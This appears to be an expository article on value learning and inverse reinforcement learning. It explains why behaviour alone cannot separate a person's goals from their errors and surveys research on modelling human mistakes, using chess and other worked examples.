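| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the lost queen |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 for doing exactly what she did, 0 for anything else | She wanted to make precisely that move |
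| Ignores the reward and always returns π | 0 for everything | She wanted nothing and moved by reflex |
| Always picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for doing exactly what she did, 0 for anything else | She wanted to avoid that move and failed completely |

The third pair is the first with both parts negated. The negative of a planner p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Negating the reward as well cancels this out, so the behaviour stays the same:

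(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

### Three explanations of the lost queen

The pairs in the table are implausible, but the same ambiguity affects explanations that people might take seriously. Suppose the player checks the board before moving when she has plenty of time, but not when she has eight seconds left. She usually plays well, but this time she lost her queen.

When a chess player moves without checking and loses her queen, the obvious explanation is that she wants to win and made an error. Suppose that moving without checking loses the queen 12% of the time, and that losing it lowers her chance of winning by 50 percentage points. Not checking then lowers her chance of winning by 6 points on average. If spending clock time on checking would lower it by 4 points, she should have checked.

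She may instead have sensibly risked her queen to avoid running out of time. If she finds losing on time humiliating, and minds a point lost through the clock twice as much as one lost on the board, checking loses her the equivalent of 8 points and saves only 6, so her planner was sound.

The last explanation is that she wants to lose but is usually bad at it, so her many good moves are failures and losing her queen is one of her rare successes. This reverses both the goal and the skill assumed in the first explanation, so both explanations predict the same moves in every game.

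An assistant should act differently in each case. It should warn the first player about the rook. The second might prefer no warning, because reading one takes time. The third would want advice on how to lose more quickly.

Chess models avoid this problem only because researchers assume that players want to win. A model can imitate moves without this assumption, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's definition of a blunder, which depends on the chance of winning, describes an error only if the player wants to win. Allie learns the value of positions from game results, which show who won but not whether either player wanted to. If we assumed that players wanted to lose and reversed the sign of every value, the data would fit equally well, and every blunder would count as a good move.

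The assumption that a chess player is trying to win is reasonable for most rated games, but it comes from what people know about chess players and not from the moves. It would be wrong about a father who lets his daughter win, or someone who loses on purpose to get weaker opponents.

### How badly an assistant can go wrong

An assistant that does not know the person's goal might look for a cautious policy that is acceptable whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to show that no such policy exists. Write V_R(A) for the total reward that the assistant's policy A is expected to produce, judged by R. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

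Reg(A, R) = max_B V_R(B) − V_R(A)

If the true reward is −R, the best policy is the one that does worst under R. The assistant's regret is then V_R(A) − min_B V_R(B), and adding the two regrets gives

Reg(A, R) + Reg(A, −R) = max_B V_R(B) − min_B V_R(B)

The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy could have under R. Whatever the assistant does, at least one of the two regrets on the left is at least half of that maximum. The person's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so observing it cannot rule out either.

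Suppose the assistant can give the chess player any chance of winning from 0% to 100%. If it gives her 70%, its regret is 0.3 if she wants to win and 0.7 if she wants to lose. The safest choice is 50%, which has a regret of 0.5 in both cases but doesn't help her achieve either goal. An assistant that commits to the wrong goal has a regret of 1.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, considered this part close to the earlier work and thought the main contribution was the argument about simplicity. Many impossibility results of this kind disappear once simpler explanations are treated as more likely, so the theorem's importance depends on that argument.

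### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Write K(π) for the complexity of the policy and K(p, R) for that of a pair. Any compatible pair produces the policy, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward. The policy can therefore be only slightly more complex than the pair:

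K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

Here c₁ is the length of the instruction to apply one to the other. The extreme pairs are also easy to build from the policy. For example, "return π whatever the reward" needs only a few instructions besides π itself, and "reward 0 for everything" needs hardly any. If c₂ is the length of these additions, then

K(extreme pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

Suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long and both additions are 100 bits. Then every compatible pair is at least 999,900 bits long, and the pair whose planner ignores rewards is at most 1,000,100. In science, a theory that only lists the observations is usually much longer than one that explains them. Here, every compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce the whole policy, so a pair that simply stores the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest one.

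The negated pair is even closer in simplicity to the sensible explanation, since it only adds two minus signs. Simplicity therefore barely helps distinguish a person who wants to win from one who wants to lose but is bad at losing.

These proofs show that the extreme pairs are nearly as simple as any other pair, but they do not show that the extreme pairs are simpler than the sensible one. A simplicity prior commonly halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its description. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all and the extreme pairs were 100 bits longer, such a prior would make the sensible pair 2^100 times as probable as any one of them.

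Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a conjecture that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. Their main reason is that a sensible pair specifies both the person's behaviour and how far each action falls short of the person's goals. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each person's offer was due to bias and explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such judgements also differ across cultures, and some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for separating goals from errors and have not found one.

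This evidence is suggestive, but it mostly shows that the sensible pair is complicated, and human behaviour is complicated too. If the brain contains something like goals and something like a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might use them. The extreme pairs would then contain the sensible one and be slightly longer. The NeurIPS reviewer also questioned this assumption in the submitted draft, but found the authors' explanation convincing. The conjecture remains unproved and is the weakest step in the argument.

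The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and all other pairs are extremely long. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a function or choosing its largest value take little code. Most ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but the paper gives no figure for the constant. The reviewer asked for one because a large constant would make the result much less impressive.

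Counting running time as well as length does not fix the simplicity argument, because the planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy itself. In machine learning, the usual counterpart of a simplicity prior is regularisation, a penalty on complicated models. In an editor's note on a blog version of Armstrong's argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof does not clearly apply to all such penalties, though he considers it suggestive.

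### Why more observations do not help

Watching a person in more situations can reveal what she wants if she always acts optimally. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguities that remain in that case into two kinds. Some are harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. Others arise because different rewards lead to the same action in a particular environment. Someone who takes the stairs may like exercise or dislike lifts, and watching her in a building with an escalator would help to tell which. The paper shows that the right choice of environments removes this second kind of ambiguity, sometimes with only a few of them.

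Their method works because it assumes a particular planner. If the planner is unknown, each new environment only adds entries to the policy, and all the extreme planner-reward pairs can still account for them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already has every entry and still cannot separate the planner from the reward.

Suppose we see the chess player in the same position with ten minutes left, and she protects her queen. We can conclude that she wanted to protect it all along only if we assume that people's slow choices reflect their goals better than their fast ones. Someone who believed that people show their real wishes when they have no time to think would conclude the opposite. The assumption about slow choices is probably right for chess, but the extra observation does not establish it.

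Real observers also never have the complete policy. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, showed that an observer may therefore be unable to predict an agent's choices, even when the agent is competent, acts optimally and has a known goal. In their example, an AI system has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, whose blood pressure also influences the outcome. Doctors want to use it for patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model of the disease, the first treatment would work for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In another, the figures are 80% and 40%. Both models fit everything the system has done and seen so far, so an observer can't tell which treatment it would choose without knowing what it believes. When the observer is trying to explain a person, the planner has to include such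 beliefs.

### Looking inside the decision

The theorem concerns behaviour, so one might hope to learn more from the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which exactly opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice has a very strong hand, and she calls when Bob bets as if his is stronger. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

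If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. This would reveal her goal, provided that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what its activity represents before inferring her goal.

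Even a fully understood program may not have a definite goal. In the blog version, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another. Complete knowledge of the machine is compatible with three descriptions of what it wants. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it. Or the switch may change what it wants. Armstrong compares the first case to coercive brain surgery, the second to release from annoying social obligations, and the third to a change in what gives someone pleasure.

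### What people assume about each other

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that were not learned from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Examples are "players in rated games want to win" and "paying more because of an irrelevant number is a mistake".

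In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts, not a fact about the world. He compares this to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. People find one interpretation natural because evolution has given them the same machinery for empathy. An AI system without that machinery could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational.

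A reader called Veedrac objected that people are physical beings with feelings, not arbitrary mathematical functions. On this view, anyone who thinks Veedrac would prefer a life of agony to a happy one is wrong. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. Whether the numbers on a temperature scale rise or fall as things get hotter is arbitrary, but some things really are hotter than others. If Veedrac is right, facts about the mind could rule out the negated pair. Those facts would still have to come from something other than behaviour, so the objection challenges Armstrong's view of preferences more than the theorem.

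### How many assumptions are needed

One modest assumption about what a person wants is enough to reject the extreme pairs. A commenter on the blog version gave the example of someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Anyone who accepts that the person wanted to do this can reject both the negated reward and the reward of 0 for everything. The commenter argued that many such examples would leave mostly harmless reward functions when combined with a few general requirements: the planner and reward should predict behaviour, the reward should favour what people do over what they don't, and neither should be too complicated.

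Armstrong replied that a huge number of other wrong rewards would survive, many of them simpler than the right one. To exclude them all, researchers would have to add so many examples that they would effectively be writing the right reward by hand. The commenter answered that the method only has to make harmful rewards rare, not identify a single correct one.

Neither side proved its case, but the lost queen shows where such requirements can fail. If a reward must favour what people do, a mistake a player makes every time will look like something she wants. Another participant suggested requiring people to be much better than chance at getting what they want. This would quickly rule out a wish to lose, because good players win too often. But it would not distinguish an error from a dislike of losing on time, and it might suggest that players value capturing pieces for its own sake, since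 they are good at that too.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, researchers label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the system learns these categories well enough to learn much more from psychology papers, novels and what people say about themselves. The labels are necessary because speech is also behaviour. Under the theorem, the chess player's remark "I didn't see the rook" could be an excuse, a joke or a way of pleasing the listener. A system that has already learned roughly what a mistake is can treat the remark as evidence of one.

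In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too similar for a system to tell apart from a few labelled examples. Armstrong considers the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay formally very close to a taste. If someone pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number, most people call it a bias, but if they pay more because the box is attractive, people may call it a preference. The system would handle situations close to its labelled examples correctly and go wrong elsewhere. Greater intelligence would not help, because the distinction itself is unclear.

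Sammy Martin, commenting on that post, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. People often act more impatiently than they say they would like to, and the difference may reveal a bias. This could reduce the number of labels needed, but it requires an assumption about whether behaviour or approval is closer to what people want.

Knowledge about human values can also narrow down what a person might want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know that he hates anchovies, a mistake becomes more likely. De Font-Reaulx adds that many values serve more basic ones. Someone who gets a flu vaccine probably does so to avoid the flu, and we can safely assume that a stranger values his health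 and so doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom.

If a few basic values explain many others, a system may need fewer assumptions than Armstrong's pessimistic scenario suggests. But a person's choice to get a vaccine shows that they want to avoid the flu only if they know what vaccines do and act sensibly on that knowledge. De Font-Reaulx therefore shows how to infer more about what a person wants while still assuming a mostly rational planner.

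### Mistakes as the hard part of the problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without a theorem. He imagined having a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. The problem was to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical difficulty, and said it was still wide open.

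Christiano argues that a more accurate model of behaviour leads only to better imitation. A perfect model of the chess player loses the queen exactly when she does. To improve on her play, a system needs a model of her mistakes to determine which of her moves to keep and which to discard. It cannot learn that model from prediction error, because a model that labels the lost queen a mistake can predict her moves as well as one that labels it a success. He thinks describing how people fall short of their goals is probably no easier than describing their behaviour in full.

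He makes an exception for narrow tasks, in which people act fairly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. His examples are driving from one place to another and playing chess with a known goal. The exception does not cover designing a city or running a company, because the consequences spread too widely and nobody can say what a person without faults would do.

The theorem and Christiano's argument show that a system can't reliably work out what people want from only their behaviour and a general preference for simplicity. The part about simplicity depends on the conjecture, except in the case of the negated pair. They don't limit how well a system can predict people, or show that the necessary assumptions are numerous or hard to find, which is where Armstrong's two scenarios differ.

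The Darmstadt researchers explained much of the difference between students' and online workers' choices about gambles by assuming that the students' choices showed preferences and the workers' deviations were noise. But the data would fit equally well with the assumption that the workers' choices showed their real preferences and that a wish to impress the experimenter distorted the students' choices. Most people would find the first reading more plausible because they expect attentive people to choose better.

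Researchers who want to infer goals therefore have to assume a planner. They have tried explicit models of human error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows what stays ambiguous under the most common planners and how wrong the assumed planner can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about goals.

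## Inferring goals with a model of human error

Someone who smokes every day but wishes he could quit behaves much like someone who enjoys smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this case to show that a model can predict a person's actions well and still be wrong about what he values. Assuming that he is rational apart from random errors doesn't help, because he makes the same mistake every day. The paper instead lists some systematic errors that people make and infers which combination of errors and preferences best explains what someone did.

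### False beliefs and temptation

Their list has two kinds of error. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They may also be inconsistent over time. Many people would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, they would rather take the $100 than wait another day for $110.

Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. If k is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, which is less than $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, while $100 in 30 days is worth only $3.23.

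Suppose Alice sets out for lunch. A vegetarian café is seven steps away, and the shortest route to it passes a doughnut shop one step before the café. Another branch of the doughnut shop is five steps away in a different direction. She values a meal at the café at 10 and doughnuts at 6, and her discount rate k is 1 per step. At the start, the café is worth 10/8 = 1.25 and the nearer doughnut shop 6/6 = 1, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop on her route, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café 10/2 = 5, so she eats doughnuts.

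Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a naive planner, because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth has the same tastes but is a sophisticated planner. She knows what would happen on the short route, so she takes a longer one that avoids the shop. In the formal model, both choose actions with a probability proportional to exp(α · EU), where α measures how reliably they choose and EU is the discounted value they expect:

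EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′, a′)]

Here U(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The two planners differ only in how they predict a′. Alice assumes that she will weigh future options by their delay from now, while Beth knows that an option will have no delay once it is in front of her.

To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues apply Bayes' rule:

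P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

Each θ contains a person's values, beliefs, type of planning, k and α. The program tries every combination on a grid and calculates how likely the observed actions are under each one. From Alice's walk, it infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she could have resisted them. With the distances above, the café must be worth between 8 and 12.

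This method can reverse the obvious conclusion about what a person prefers. Evans and colleagues gave the program three walks by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and once took the long way round to the café. A model that leaves out people's time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random error. Their program gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because temptation explains the two doughnut lunches and the wish to avoid it explains the detour.

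The walker is invented, so Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought she preferred the café. This is weak support, because with so few people the result is compatible with an even split. In a clearer experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

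Without that background, people more often suggested false beliefs or a liking for one branch of the doughnut shop, and the program ranked the same three explanations highest. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) reports similar agreement in a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and a block-stacking task, where a model of people who plan imperfectly explained human judgements about goals better than rival models. These experiments show that the models' interpretations of behaviour match people's, which may themselves be wrong.

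The method avoids the no-free-lunch theorem by allowing only a few planners, all of which try to get what the person values. This rules out, for example, someone who wants to eat badly and fails. It also means the method will misinterpret any error that none of these planners makes.

### Learning the errors from data

Assuming the wrong kind of human error can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant might then delete her draft so that she could do it again. Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner,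 the process that turns a person's goals into actions, from behaviour.

The model of the person is a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure resembles a standard planning algorithm. It receives a map and a reward for each square, and predicts how the person will move. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the person's behaviour. Alternatively, the network can stay fixed while training adjusts the rewards until the predictions match.

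Behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. Both versions of their method assume that a person plans the same way in similar situations. One version also requires some tasks in which the person's goal is known, so that it can learn the planner there before inferring goals elsewhere. The other also assumes that people plan nearly optimally. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

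Chess could supply tasks with known goals, but their use is limited because a system would have to assume that people plan similarly in other tasks. A player's chess errors may reveal little about how she chooses a phone contract. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

They tested the method on 12 kinds of simulated person, half of which also chose with some randomness. Each run used 8,000 demonstrations on 14-by-14 grids. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would get if it pursued the inferred goals. The first four methods use the network, while the last uses an almost exact planning algorithm and assumes the person plans optimally.

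| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume noisy rationality | Learn planner from known goals | Learn planner and goals together | Exact algorithm, assume optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Noisily rational | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Naive about temptation | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
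| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than using the same network and assuming that people are optimal or noisily rational. But the network plans imprecisely. When the person was optimal, the exact algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, about ten points more than the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss of precision far outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases.

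That conclusion holds only for people who choose without noise. The exact algorithm did well with all six of these people, even though five had biases it did not model. It failed badly with some of the noisy people, and did worse than the learned planners over all 12. An exact algorithm that assumed noisy rationality would have been a fairer comparison.

The experiment also shows that a model can predict behaviour well without recovering the person's goals. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on a perfect planner, pursuing the inferred goals earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet for an optimal person, this version predicted 72.4% of moves on maps with new walls, compared with 63.6% for the version that recovered the goals well. Without the assumption that people plan nearly optimally, the network had found another combination of planner and reward that fitted the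 behaviour.

### When a wrong assumption is worse than none

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a better model of error could improve inference if planning were exact. They started from the Bellman equation, which gives the value V of a situation for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

For each action a, the planner considers the probability P of each next situation s′, the immediate reward r, and the value of what follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Chan and colleagues represented different errors by changing different parts of the equation.

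| Part changed | Resulting error |
|---|---|
| The choice of the best action (max) | Choosing worse actions at random, as in noisy rationality |
| The probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism, or misjudging how predictable events are |
| The reward r | Caring less about each extra unit of gain or loss, and weighing losses differently from gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
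| The discounting, or the number of steps considered | Short-sightedness |

They simulated all the people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the inference. Their simplest test used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. After watching up to 30 actions, the observer gave each reward function a probability. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower is better. If all 64 are equally likely at the start, an observer who learns nothing scores 4.16.

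Chan and colleagues found that an observer who wrongly assumed a person was noisily rational could score worse than one who learned nothing from her behaviour, because the observer could become confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a person has two possible goals, equally likely at first. An observer who ignores her behaviour has a log loss of 0.69, where lower is better. If a wrong model of her planning leads the observer to give her true goal a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.0, and watching her for longer may increase it.

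For example, in a small grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she plans only four steps ahead and never considers a more distant one. A noisily rational person would usually go there only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one. The observer, assuming she is noisily rational, therefore concludes that she values the two about equally, when she may value the distant one far more. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality also did great harm in a driving simulation.

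The model of error does not have to be perfect, though. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of error but misjudged its strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This was also true when the observer confused planning a fixed number of steps ahead with discounting the future too heavily, which are both forms of short-sightedness.

### Why mistakes can reveal goals

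Chan and colleagues found that an observer with enough data and a correct model of a person's errors can sometimes make more accurate inferences about that person than about a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one setting of every type of error except the one based on prospect theory. Strong optimism helped most in the random worlds. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

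The reason is that behaviour is informative about a goal only if it would have been different under another goal. The mutual information between the reward θ and the policy π measures this:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ) is the observer's uncertainty about a person's reward before learning that person's policy, and H(θ | π) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a rational person would do the same thing whatever her reward, the two are equal and the observer learns nothing about the reward from her behaviour.

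In the driving simulation, a driver wants to keep up her speed and merge into the right lane, where two slower cars are travelling. The observer has to work out which of four weights she places on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars at every weight. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same when speed mattered little to them, but went off the road to overtake when it mattered a lot.

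| Steps planned ahead | Score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability of the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Guessing would give a probability of 25%, so the observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted drivers. The other two scores are almost exactly what we would expect if the driver behaved differently at two of the four weights when planning three steps ahead, and at one when planning five.

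Random errors can be informative for the same reason. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between an option worth θ and one worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first option if θ is positive, so her choices do not show how large θ is. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes the first option 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2, and 95% if θ is 3. With enough choices, an observer can work out θ from how often she chooses the worthless option.

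This works only if the observer knows β. The probability of a correct choice depends on β multiplied by θ, so a careful person who cares a little can behave exactly like a careless person who cares a lot. The extra information comes from combining behaviour with an accurate model of error, so the results show what a good model could achieve, not that people's mistakes are informative to an observer who doesn't yet understand them.

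*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result, that a person's preferences between different mistakes are easier to identify from decisions made with incomplete information. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient or send him home. If tests always show who is ill, she treats the ill and sends the others home, and we learn nothing about which mistake she would regret more. If she treats patients who have only a 30% chance of being ill, she must consider a missed illness at least 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (0.7/0.3). The paper also proves that uncertain decisions can allow exact identification of these preferences even when the person does not decide optimally.

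### How accurate the model of error has to be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so its usefulness depends on whether small mistakes in the model cause only small mistakes about goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case they can cause large ones in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed planner and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the planner's in every situation, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

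The proof relies on a very specific quirk. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer has recorded one choice. If her reward parameter is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the assumed planner to pick a number in a tiny interval around that choice. If the interval is narrow enough, she still almost never picks a number in it, so her overall behaviour hardly differs from the planner's. But the recorded choice is in the interval, so it is strong evidence that her parameter is below 0.001, and an observer who doesn't know about the quirk misses this.

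Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, and they proved a more encouraging result under an extra condition:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E_s[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ the inferred one, π* the person's policy and π̃ the one the observer assumes. The right-hand side averages the divergence between the two policies over the situations the person reaches. If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a distance of about 0.2. Reducing the divergence to a quarter halves that distance.

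The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with c setting the minimum curvature. Roughly, if making train travel more attractive has made someone less likely to drive, making it even more attractive cannot make her more likely to drive. This rules out quirks like the one in the worst case. The condition does not hold for every ordinary task, as Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. The bound also assumes that the data identify a single best reward.

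Even when the condition holds, the bound may be too loose to be useful. For someone whose discount factor is γ* when the observer assumes γ̃, Hong and colleagues show that

average divergence ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the limit is 640. A policy that chooses among four actions at random is never more than 1.39 from any other policy, so a limit of 640 tells us nothing.

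Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the craft moved. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with increasing amounts of the imitated human play. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the share of human play increased.

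This is better evidence than a simulated bias, because the mistakes came from real players. But each model in the series contained more of the correct answer than the last, whereas a researcher trying to improve a model of human error may make it less accurate. The goal was also a single number that the experimenters had chosen.

### Which goals behaviour can identify

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because two rewards can be close together and still favour different actions. For example, if two options have values of 0.01 and 0, swapping the values barely changes the parameters but reverses which option is better. Multiplying values of 1 and 0 by 100 changes the parameters much more, but the same option remains better. Skalse and Abate instead compare rewards by how badly someone could do under one reward by pursuing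 the other.

Skalse and Abate analysed three common planners: perfect optimality, noisy rationality, and maximum causal entropy, in which a person gains from varying her actions as well as from the reward. Even if the system assumes the right planner, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that for all three planners this ambiguity is harmless as long as the system uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it. There is no such guarantee in a new environment.

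Suppose a woman crosses a bridge every morning to reach a bakery. One reward function values crossing the bridge, and another values arriving at the bakery. The same route is best under both, so an assistant can use either. If the bakery moves to her side of the river, an assistant using the first reward function will still direct her across the bridge. This limitation matters because a main reason to infer a goal, instead of copying behaviour, is to act well in new situations.

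*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that how well an observer can infer goals using a wrong model of the planner depends strongly on what is wrong with the model. An observer who assumes perfect optimality cannot tolerate any misspecification. One who assumes noisy rationality can tolerate many kinds, and one who assumes maximum causal entropy is somewhere in between.

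Assuming the wrong value of β can be harmless. Suppose the better of two options is worth 0.5 more and the person's β is 4. She chooses it with odds of about 7 to 1. An observer who assumes that β is 10 infers a difference of only 0.2, but still identifies the better option. If β is the same everywhere, the mistake shrinks all differences in value by the same factor, so it does not change which action is best.

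None of the three planners gives reliable inferences if the discount factor or the model of what actions lead to is wrong. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.95 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger one 100 steps later. The later reward must be worth 169 to her, because 169 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer that it is worth only 2.7, because the difference between the two factors compounds at every step.

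Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed planner can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that assuming the right type of error is often enough, because that finding describes performance in particular simulations, whereas Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee. A wrong discount factor also matters less in short tasks, so an observer could reasonably rely on an approximate model to infer what someone wants for lunch, but not what she wants from her career.

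### Inferring how far someone thinks ahead

Noisy rationality does not account well for limited thinking time, because it makes the probability of an action depend on how good the action is but not on how hard it is to find. For example, if an obvious capture in chess and the first move of a long combination are equally strong, the formula predicts that a player with eight seconds left will choose them equally often.

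Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, represent the limit directly. They assume that a person runs a search or some other step-by-step calculation and stops after b steps. The observer cannot see b, so the model averages over its possible values:

P(a | s) = Σ_b p(b | group) · π(a | s, R, b)

Here π(a | s, R, b) is the probability that someone with reward R chooses action a in state s after b steps of thought, and p(b | group) is how often people in a group stop after b steps. Training finds the budgets, and where necessary the rewards, that make the recorded actions most likely. The computation is manageable because a search of 100 steps includes every shorter search, so one run gives the predictions for all the smaller budgets.

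The player who moved the knight shielding her queen may have stopped early, looking only at the knight's destination. Suppose players who stop there make that move 90% of the time, while those who look one move further make it 2% of the time. If 12% of a group make the move, about 11% of the group must have stopped early, since 0.11 × 90% + 0.89 × 2% ≈ 12%. The probability that a player who made the move stopped early is then about 85%. The model can therefore explain the lost queen without supposing that she wanted to lose it, but only because it assumes that players search for good moves.

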